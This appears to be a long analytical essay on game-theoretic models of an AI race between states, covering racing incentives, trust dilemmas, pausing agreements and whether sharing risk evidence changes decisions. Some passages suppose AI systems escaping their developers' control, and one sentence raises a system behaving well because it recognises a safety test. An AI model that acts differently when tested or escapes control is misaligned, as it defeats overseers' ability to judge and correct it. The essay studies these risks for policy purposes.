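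In an invented example, the project costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each side, and the side that comes second gains nothing from a safe system. If a safe system is worth V, deploying first is worth 0.8V − 20 − 8, and coming second is worth −20. The expected loss of 20 from catastrophe is the same either way, so each side prefers to deploy first whenever V is above 10. But deploying is worth more than zero only if V is above 35. Values between 10 and 35 fall in what Tan calls the "suicide region," where each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If V is 20, the first mover expects −12 and the other side expects −20.

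| | Catastrophe costs each side 100 | Catastrophe costs each side 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side races to deploy if V is above | 10 | 10 |
| Deploying pays for the first mover if V is above | 35 | 60 |
| Deploying pays for both sides together if V is above | 60 | 110 |

A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without changing the point at which the race begins. Tan therefore expects that even a serious accident would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

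Tan proposes two ways to do that. Under private liability, a developer would deposit money before deploying a system and forfeit it if the system had no independent safety certificate. Because only the first mover faces this cost, it does not cancel out. To make the first mover as careful as a planner who counted both sides' losses, the liability would have to be twice each side's loss from a catastrophe, or 200 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the losses from global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help, especially against accidents that people would survive. The United States and China face a further obstacle because there is no authority above them to hold the deposit.

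The other remedy is prize sharing, in which the winner promises the loser part of the gains. In the example, a share of 42% for the loser would raise the point at which the race begins from 10 to 60. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the share has to be to half. Tan wants to combine the two measures, because a state that expected total dominance might be willing to forfeit its deposit. However, a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone else could also break its promise to share.

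Tan also considers the case where each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's. In the example, a side that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% for its own system and 25% for its rival's will deploy once V is above 3.75, instead of 10. If it puts the rival's risk at 30%, it will deploy even a system worth nothing, just to deploy before its rival does. The two sides cannot both be right about whose system is safer, so honest misjudgment can make a conflict of interests worse.

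The two sides in Tan's basic model have the same payoffs and the same view of the risk. At a V of 20, both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would leave each with 0. They race because Tan assumes that if one side doesn't deploy, the other will. State B, by contrast, would go ahead even if its rival stopped. The suicide region therefore shows that well-informed states can run a terrible risk, but it is weaker evidence that they want to. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race when the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

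### Racing in the laboratory

Researchers can use experiments to hold payoffs and information fixed and test whether people still behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them.

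Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, which wiped out all of the player's earnings if they won or tied. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the race, each participant chose among gambles for money, which measured their risk tolerance.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that risk-tolerant people would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players behaved much the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalyzed the results and found practically no correlation (−0.015) between risk tolerance and Unsafe play among 341 people.

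The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In one of Fernández Domingos and Han's analyses, covering 2,888 decisions, a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, as Stafford and colleagues would expect of a capable laggard. This result is less secure because it depends on which other factors the analysis includes and on what the player did in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

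The prize explains why even cautious people might take risks in this game. If both players choose Safe for all nine rounds, each ends with 59 points, including half the prize. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the highest-risk group, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected total is 99 points. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds, and the payoffs could explain much of that.

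Pham and colleagues then gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Play varied more among the human players than within any one model. Telling a model to act as the most daring executive instead of the most cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

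These differences need not reflect risk tolerance, because a model's choices are weak evidence of its risk tolerance if it cannot calculate the expected payoffs. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

Participants given the same payoffs and information behaved very differently, but their measured risk tolerance did not explain the differences. This is only modest evidence against risk tolerance as a separate cause of racing, because the participants were individuals playing for small sums, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A government deciding whether to endanger its whole population, and everyone else's, may think differently.

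### Whether there is a prize to win

Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that extinction leaves no winner is decisive only if catastrophe is nearly certain. Tan adds that a state in a race chooses between a small chance of controlling the outcome and no chance at all.

A more damaging objection is that winning might bring much less than governments expect. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only 292 people. He thinks a lead of a few years could even let one side disable the other's nuclear forces by finding its submarines with better sensors and sabotaging its missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

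The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubts this in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A country can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile physically would probably miss some, which might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, points out that much greater military power did not bring the United States political success in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. Even a large lead over China might therefore fall short of what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate the world completely.

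A technological lead won the Gulf War quickly, but it did not let the occupiers remake Iraq later. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War is therefore more relevant to a government that mainly fears military defeat, while Mateusz's example of the occupation is more relevant to one that hopes to impose its values on a rival. A rival's nuclear weapons would make it harder to do either, winning quickly or imposing values, unless AI can neutralize them.

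Defenders of the conflict view can reply that a limited advantage is still worth having, and that governments act on what they believe the prize to be. Both points are fair, but the second implies that a government racing for a dominance AI cannot deliver has made an honest mistake, about the prize rather than the danger. Suppose State A learns that it would lose only 5 if its rival won, instead of the 30 it feared. Its threshold drops from 40% to 15%, so it would now refuse a 20% risk. Evidence about what AI can do for its owner could therefore persuade a state to hold back when evidence about safety had not.

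The conflict view also depends on claims about what rivals want, and its supporters often give little evidence for them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz's own reading is that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and was mostly interested in specific uses. If so, an American crash program could provoke China to race for AGI.

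Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research organization in Virginia, argue that China favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while counting on American courts to make American companies comply. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under Cold War agreements. They also say that China knows it is behind in several critical areas. But a state could sincerely want a treaty because it is behind, or because it fears losing control of AI, so China's support for arms control doesn't show which motive it has.

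Aschenbrenner is more candid, writing that he does "not know the intentions" of the Chinese leadership and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. He argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that, and that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. His argument holds even if China wants nothing unusual, because it requires only that the United States cannot be sure of China's intentions. China could make the same argument about the United States.

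## The case that states share an interest but distrust each other

Once State A learns that the true risk is 20%, it would rather that nobody built the system. If its rival has reached the same conclusion, neither government is wrong about the technology and neither wants to gamble, but both may go ahead because each expects the other to. They would then be acting on a misjudgment of each other, rather than on an honest mistake about AI or divergent interests.

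Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI even though both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. In what the paper calls the suicide region, both sides would prefer that nobody deployed the technology, so distrust could also explain the race.

### Two ways to misjudge a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of this kind of misjudgment in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, two states want only to be secure, but each mistakes the other for an aggressor. When one arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. In the deterrence model, a state mistakes an aggressor for a reasonable power that concessions will satisfy, and the aggressor concludes that it can safely demand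 more. The First World War is the usual example of the spiral, and the Second World War is the usual example of failed deterrence. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states in both models bring on war through policies they wrongly expect to make the rival comply.

A spiral could start if a government mistook its rival's ordinary AI industry for a bid for dominance and launched a crash program. The rival, which had not planned a crash program, would then have a reason to launch one. Slowing down to reassure the rival would reduce this risk, but it would be a mistake if the rival used the time to take the lead. Speeding up to prevent that would make a spiral more likely.

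In an earlier article, Jervis observed that Cold War scholars who feared a spiral and those who favored deterrence disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted, rather than about how states behave. He complained that the first group assumed the Soviet Union was acting out of fear of the West and gave little or no evidence for it. Anyone who blames the AI race on distrust likewise needs evidence that both governments are racing out of fear, because the explanation fails if either would race for the prize even if it trusted the other.

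A state can judge its rival correctly and still distrust it. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes spirals fueled by misperception from "tragic" ones that stem from competition for security. Two governments could each correctly believe that the other is peaceful today and still build risky frontier AI, because neither can be sure what the other will do next year.

### The Manhattan Trap

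In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligent AI would bring military dominance, and that governments are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both assumptions hold, a race is a terrible idea for three reasons.

One risk is war. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the United States about to neutralize its deterrent would have reason to attack American data centers and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this if its rivals had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work for something so large. Its rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race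 would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Spying does not remove the problem, since a rival that can steal the research keeps up, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

Another is loss of control. To overpower every other military, an AI system would have to improve too quickly for any other country to catch up, and methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement.

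The last danger is that a coup could end the democracy the United States was racing to protect, even if it won the race. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier.

All three dangers make building alone less attractive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would hold back if it believed its rival would too. In their example, the United States cares only about survival and would run a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, it would hold back, without any change in its goals or its view of the technology.

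This argument depends on assumptions taken from other work. A government that expects AI to bring a useful military edge, but not dominance, has less reason to fear an attack or a coup. It also has less reason to race, though the smaller advantage could still tempt it to build alone.

### How the risk changes the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Economists also call this a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) describe global AI competition as a stag hunt too, but mainly because countries would gain more from cooperating on trade and policy than from working alone.

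*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show the difference. Suppose that building them costs 1, and that a state with nuclear weapons can take 2 from a rival without them. A state that builds alone gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whether or not its rival builds, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Launching the weapons, by contrast, is a trust dilemma. A state that strikes first suffers retaliation and ends up at −2, worse than the 0 it gets from peace. But if it expects an attack, it does slightly better by striking as well (−4) than by waiting (−5), because its strike destroys some of the rival's missiles. The post's reply to Hunter Ash is that if building AGI is the same as "firing" it, the choice to build resembles the choice to launch.

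The post's model of the AI race has two equal states. The winner gains W and the loser loses W. With probability q the winner loses control of its AI, and both states lose D. W and q correspond to B and p in the decision rule. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds, nothing happens. The table gives one state's expected payoff with W = 10 and D = 90, the same values used for State A.

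| | Formula | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −qD | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −26 |

If the rival builds, building too is always better, by (1 − q)W. What changes is the best reply to a rival that holds back. By the decision rule, with mutual restraint worth 0, building alone is better if

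q < W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that value and a trust dilemma above it. With these payoffs, the value is 10%, which is State A's original risk threshold. At a risk of 5%, a state would rather build alone (a payoff of 5) than have both hold back (0). At 20%, building alone has a payoff of −10, so the state would rather have both hold back.

At a risk of 20%, the decision depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is t, holding back is worth −26(1 − t) and building is worth −10t − 18(1 − t). The two are equal when t is 8/18, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. In general, this required trust is (1 − q)W / qD, which comes to 81% at a risk of 12% and only 11% at a risk of 50%.

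On these figures, a state facing a risk just above the crossover would have to be almost certain of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. This qualifies the post's conclusion that any risk above the crossover is enough to make an agreement feasible. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, but they run companies, and governments may see the danger differently.

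The crossover formula does not depend on how bad it is to lose, and the post uses this to counter the argument that a country must race because defeat would be intolerable. Fear of defeat still matters because it raises how much a state needs to trust its rival. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, the crossover would stay at 10%, but at a risk of 20% a state would need to be 62% confident in its rival, up from 44%.

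For given payoffs, beliefs about the risk determine whether two states' interests conflict. Suppose the true risk is 20% but both governments believe it is 5%. Each wants to build regardless of what the other does, so an observer would see a conflict of interests. If both learned the truth, the conflict would disappear, but each would still have to decide whether to trust the other, which safety tests could not settle. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

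### When one state is ahead

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two states are equal. Each state can race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A pause removes the risk from that state's own system but slows it down. Unlike in the previous model, a state that pauses can still win. They find four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe.
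- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give the thresholds between the worlds. If two evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, both race when catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in the Trust world. When it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced.

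Now suppose one state has a large lead, so that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. But a leader that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe, so the overall risk drops from 15% to less than 6%, and the leader prefers to pause. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, so it prefers to race, and the result is Subversion.

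Better assurances would not help here, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused. Neither state has misjudged the other, and both suffer equally from a catastrophe. Their interests conflict only because one of them is behind. In this example, the laggard would join the pause if catastrophe were at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A smaller lead would also remove the problem, because with the same settings Subversion occurs only if the leader would win more than 79% of the time.

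Two changes make a pause easier in a level race. The table shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before a state pauses.

| Level race | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

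Uncertainty helps because a state gains less from a sprint if it is unsure whether superintelligence is possible or how to build it. This benefit would fade as the route became clearer.

Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings, polls and new safety institutes since 2023 show that governments see the cost of catastrophe as rising. Those signs are weak evidence of whether the cost has passed any of these thresholds. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay based on their paper, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

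### A choice between fast and careful development

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses only whether to speed up by spending less on reducing risk. A careful country facing a fast one wins with probability x, which is below one-half. If either speeds up, both lose c. A country that speeds up against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) times the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, which here has the structure of a trust dilemma.

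Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and two careful countries are equally likely to win. If a careful country wins 25% of the time against a fast one, a country gains 2 by speeding up against a careful rival. Neither then has reason to speed up while the other is careful, as long as the expected harm to it from doing so is above 2. If the careful country wins 40% of the time, expected harm above 0.8 is enough. Countries can therefore hold back at a lower level of danger if cutting corners adds little speed.

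Subversion cannot arise in Abraham and colleagues' model, because one fast country is enough to bring the full harm on both. Once its rival has sped up, a country prevents none of that harm by staying careful. In Roussel and colleagues' model, staying careful can still help, because a careful winner prevents the catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable if the catastrophe is the winner losing control of its AI. But the harm in Abraham and colleagues' model also includes new weapons and instability between great powers, which a reckless rival could cause no matter who came first.

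Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round and returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose speeding up brings a net gain of 1, so that a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual care is still stable as long as it yields at least 0.11 more per round from ordinary AI than speeding up would. At 50%, it has to yield at least 1 more, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer.

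### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026, Amodei urged AI developers to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, which he called pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two rival firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to advance at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike at any time once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, but not before.

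In one of their examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The table applies their results to this case, with a constant risk of disaster per unit of time whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

| Risk per unit of time | Equilibrium if progress is visible | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress at which pacing survives |
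|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | None |
| 0.7 | Racing or pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Any |

The lower cutoff, 0.5, is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. When the risk is below 0.5, both are better off racing. The upper cutoff, 1, is what a firm gains by keeping up with a rival that will race regardless. When the risk is between the two cutoffs, both firms are better off if both pace, but each will pace only if it expects the other to.

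The cutoffs differ because each firm's progress harms the other. If almost all of a firm's gains came at its rival's expense, the lower cutoff would fall close to zero while the upper one stayed at 1. Even a small danger would then make mutual pacing possible, but the firms could still end up racing. This may better describe two governments that value AI mainly for military advantage, because neither gains much if both advance equally.

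Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If this research proceeds at 90% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium at a risk of 0.4, where it was previously the only one.

At a risk of 0.9, two level firms each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit by pacing and 0.345 by racing. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a firm with a small lead that slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival races throughout, slowing down earns the leader 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing, so the leader races. This small expected loss is enough to keep both firms from pacing, which would leave them much better off.

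Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can race for a while before its rival finds out. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lasting lead. At a risk of 0.9, firms can sustain pacing with a delay in detection of up to 0.61 units of time, enough for a cheat to get 0.3 units of capability ahead. At a risk of 0.7, they can sustain it with only a third of that delay. With any delay, both firms may also end up racing, however great the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased systems.

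If the results carry over to the United States and China, pacing would require a large concession from the government that is ahead, because in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium the leader slows or stops until the follower has caught up. Unlike a company, which can treat its lead as a source of profit, a government may see its lead as a matter of national security.

### If the loser's AI is also dangerous

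*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent anyone from building it. The post's author acknowledges in a comment that the result changes if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each state's system has its own 20% chance of escaping control, and one escape causes a catastrophe. If both states build, the risk rises to 36% and each expects a payoff of −32.4. A state that holds back while its rival builds expects −26, so it should hold back whatever the rival does. With W = 10 and D = 90, this holds at any risk per system above 11%, so the trust dilemma exists only between 10% and 11%.

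If a second escaped system would cause a catastrophe only half the time, the range widens to between 10% and 22%. So for states that understand the danger, distrust explains a race well mainly if joining it adds little to the risk. If each new project adds a lot, a state that races has probably underestimated the danger or values winning much more than State A does.

### A partner that would not hold back

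The view also requires the risk to be above both states' crossovers. State B's crossover is 30%, so at a risk of 20% State A faces a trust dilemma while State B faces a prisoner's dilemma. State B will build even if it is certain that State A won't, and State A, knowing this, does better by building too. State A would sincerely describe its motive as distrust, and it would be right to distrust State B.

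The same thing happens if the rival has State A's payoffs but believes the risk is 5%. It would build because it expects to gain 5 points, and a promise from State A to hold back would only encourage it. Distrust becomes the obstacle only once both governments see the risk as high and each knows that the other does, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the danger.

### Restraint that nobody can see

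In a trust dilemma, a mutual race is an equilibrium, as is mutual restraint, because even a perfectly rational state will build if it expects its rival to. Each state's restraint depends on what it thinks the other expects, so a rumor of a secret project could undo an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that two rational governments that recognized each other as rational might need little more to trust an agreement, since neither would have a reason to break it.

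Governments can see a rival's new data centers more easily than what runs inside them. Fearful and ambitious states also look much the same from outside, because both build data centers. The behavior that distrust is supposed to explain therefore does not show that distrust caused it, a weakness Jervis found in spiral theories. A state's response to a credible assurance would be better evidence, but states seldom receive one.

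Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough for states to cooperate, because the worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less trust each side needs. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is then better for any state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating. That threshold depends on how bad they assume a race to be. For State A at a risk of 12%, the required trust was 81%.

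### Keeping an agreement as the risk falls

In most of these models, the risk is fixed, but a pause is meant to reduce it. Suppose two states stop at a risk of 20% and spend the time on safety research. Once the risk falls to 5%, building alone is worth 5 again and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Both governments can foresee this, so each has a reason to prepare in secret during the pause. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that pausing would stop being rational once further safety work was worth less to a state than getting ahead of its rival.

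A breakdown at that point would do less damage than a race today. With State A's payoffs, each side loses 4.5 in a race at a risk of 5%, instead of 18. Changes of government are a separate threat, because a party that wants to win the next election may care more about quick results than about an agreement its predecessors signed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid part of the problem by advancing in step with safety research instead of stopping. They never have a stock of newly safe technology to rush for, and breaking away always means taking on new risk.

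## Whether shared information changes the decision

State A stopped once it learned the true risk, and State B did not. Sharing information does not always correct an honest mistake, because two governments can have all the same evidence and still disagree about the risk. Evidence can also change what states do when their interests conflict, and some kinds of information make a race more dangerous.

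### Sharing evidence without reaching agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a theoretical reason to expect that sharing information will work. A person's prior is the probability they give an event before seeing any evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling them to each other, as long as they trust each other.

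Aumann's example is a coin that may be biased. Two people first treat every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because three heads and a tail also give an estimate of 2/3. But if they keep revising and announcing their estimates, they eventually reach the same one.

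In principle, then, two governments could agree on a risk by exchanging only their estimates, without revealing secret evidence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that their shared estimate would be as accurate as one based on their combined evidence.

Bostrom and colleagues note that if actors who could each go ahead alone met these conditions, they would all make the same estimate and the unilateralist's curse would disappear. But they doubt that the theorem applies to most practical disagreements, mainly because it assumes identical priors. The theorem also requires the actors to know that the others are rational, and making honest estimates common knowledge can be as hard as sharing the data behind them.

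Suppose one government puts the probability that a new AI system would escape control at 1%, and another puts it at 50%. They run a test together and get a worrying result, which both agree is three times as likely if the system would escape control as if it would not. The first government should now put the probability at about 3% and the second at 75%. They still disagree widely, even though they have the same evidence, interpret it the same way and have made no error in reasoning.

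More evidence would narrow the gap. After three independent results of this kind, the first government's estimate would be 21% and the second's 96%. If both had State A's risk threshold of 10%, both would now hold back. Governments with different estimates can therefore make the same decision, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of their thresholds.

Sharing information is less likely to produce agreement if governments also disagree about what the evidence means. One government might treat good behavior in a safety test as strong evidence that a system is safe. Another might suspect that the system behaved well because it recognized the test. A long series of successful tests would reassure the first government but do little to change the second's view.

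Disagreement about AI risk probably comes at least partly from different priors. The survey that Roussel and colleagues cite shows that even specialists disagree about the risk, although they can read much the same published research. There are no past cases of superhuman AI to count, so an estimate depends heavily on a person's starting assumptions. But companies and governments hold unpublished test results, so some people may disagree because they have seen different evidence. Sharing that evidence would reduce that part of the disagreement. If a disagreement persisted after a full exchange of evidence, different priors would be a more likely explanation.

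The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily," which might count against Harsanyi's view, but he thought the evidence inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. He also passed on the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information, which would be one source of motivated belief.

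### When states are partly mistaken and partly at odds

Even if sharing information removed every error, states would still have different preferences. Suppose four states can each carry out a project that is worth −1 to them on average. Its value to each state varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6, and each state estimates that value with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.8. If preferences and errors are independent and normally distributed, the states' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

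If each state acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 50%. If every state learns exactly what the project is worth to it, the states differ only in their preferences, and the chance falls to 1 − Φ(1/0.6)⁴, or 18%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The table adds a case with the two standard deviations swapped. It also shows the result if the states pool their estimates, which reduces their errors but does not eliminate them.

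| Four states | Mostly error (error 0.8, preference 0.6) | Mostly preference (error 0.6, preference 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 50% | 50% |
| They pool their estimates | 25% | 38% |
| Each learns the true value | 18% | 36% |

Sharing information helps a lot in the first case and less in the second, although the two look the same before anyone shares anything. Pooling information provides most of the benefit. More research would then reduce the danger only from 25% to 18%, or from 38% to 36%.

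Shared information can lead states to go ahead as well as to stop. In the mostly-error case, about four out of five states that would go ahead on their own estimates would stop if they knew the truth. But nearly two in five of the states that would actually gain from the project hold back at first because they underestimate its value to them, which hides a conflict of interests. They go ahead once they learn the truth.

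Evidence can also change the decision of a state that has different preferences, if it shows that the risk is high enough. State B, whose threshold is 30%, would stop if it learned that the risk was 40%.

### What a rival can credibly say

Aumann's theorem requires people to trust each other's announcements, and a government that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a receiver knows an informed sender wants something different, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The more their preferences differ, the less informative the messages can be. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because the sender can lie without penalty and the receiver cannot check.

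In the standard case, the sender knows a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which we can take to be how dangerous an AI system is. The receiver chooses a level of caution and wants it to equal the danger. The sender wants it to be higher than the danger by an amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the level that side wants.

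If the receiver believed precise figures, the sender would always report a danger b higher than the truth. The receiver would learn to discount the figures, and precise communication would break down. With a bias of 0.05, however, the sender can still honestly report one of three ranges:

- **Low danger**, from 0 to 0.133, after which the receiver chooses 0.067.
- **Medium danger**, from 0.133 to 0.467, after which it chooses 0.3.
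- **High danger**, from 0.467 to 1, after which it chooses 0.733.

With these boundaries, the sender has no incentive to lie. If the true danger is exactly 0.133, the sender wants a caution level of 0.183. The receiver's responses to "low" and "medium" are equally far from that level, so the sender does equally well with either message. Below the boundary it prefers to say "low," and above it "medium."

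Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general formulas. Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, and N different messages are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

At a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender can use at most three. At a bias of 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two messages, so even two are impossible and the sender can convey nothing. The last column of the table shows how much of the receiver's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, remains after the most informative exchange possible.

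| Bias | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, from 0.023 to 0.737 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 100% |

States with moderately conflicting interests can therefore still share useful information. The reported ranges are narrowest where the danger is low, because a sender that wants more caution has little reason to understate the danger. Its warnings are vaguer, and at a bias of 0.2, "high danger" could mean anything from 0.1 to 1.

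In an AI race, the bias may be far above 0.25. In the model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state loses if its rival builds AI safely and loses even more if the rival's AI escapes control. The state wants its rival to stop whatever the risk, so it would issue the same warning whether its own tests were alarming or reassuring. A rival that understood this would learn nothing from the warning, even if it were true.

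New evidence can widen the conflict of interest. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) models a sender whose bias is proportional to both sides' estimate of a second fact, so a higher estimate makes their later communication less informative. For AI, the second fact could be how much power the technology gives its owner. If governments learned that AI gives more power than they had thought, each might have more reason to mislead the other about the danger.

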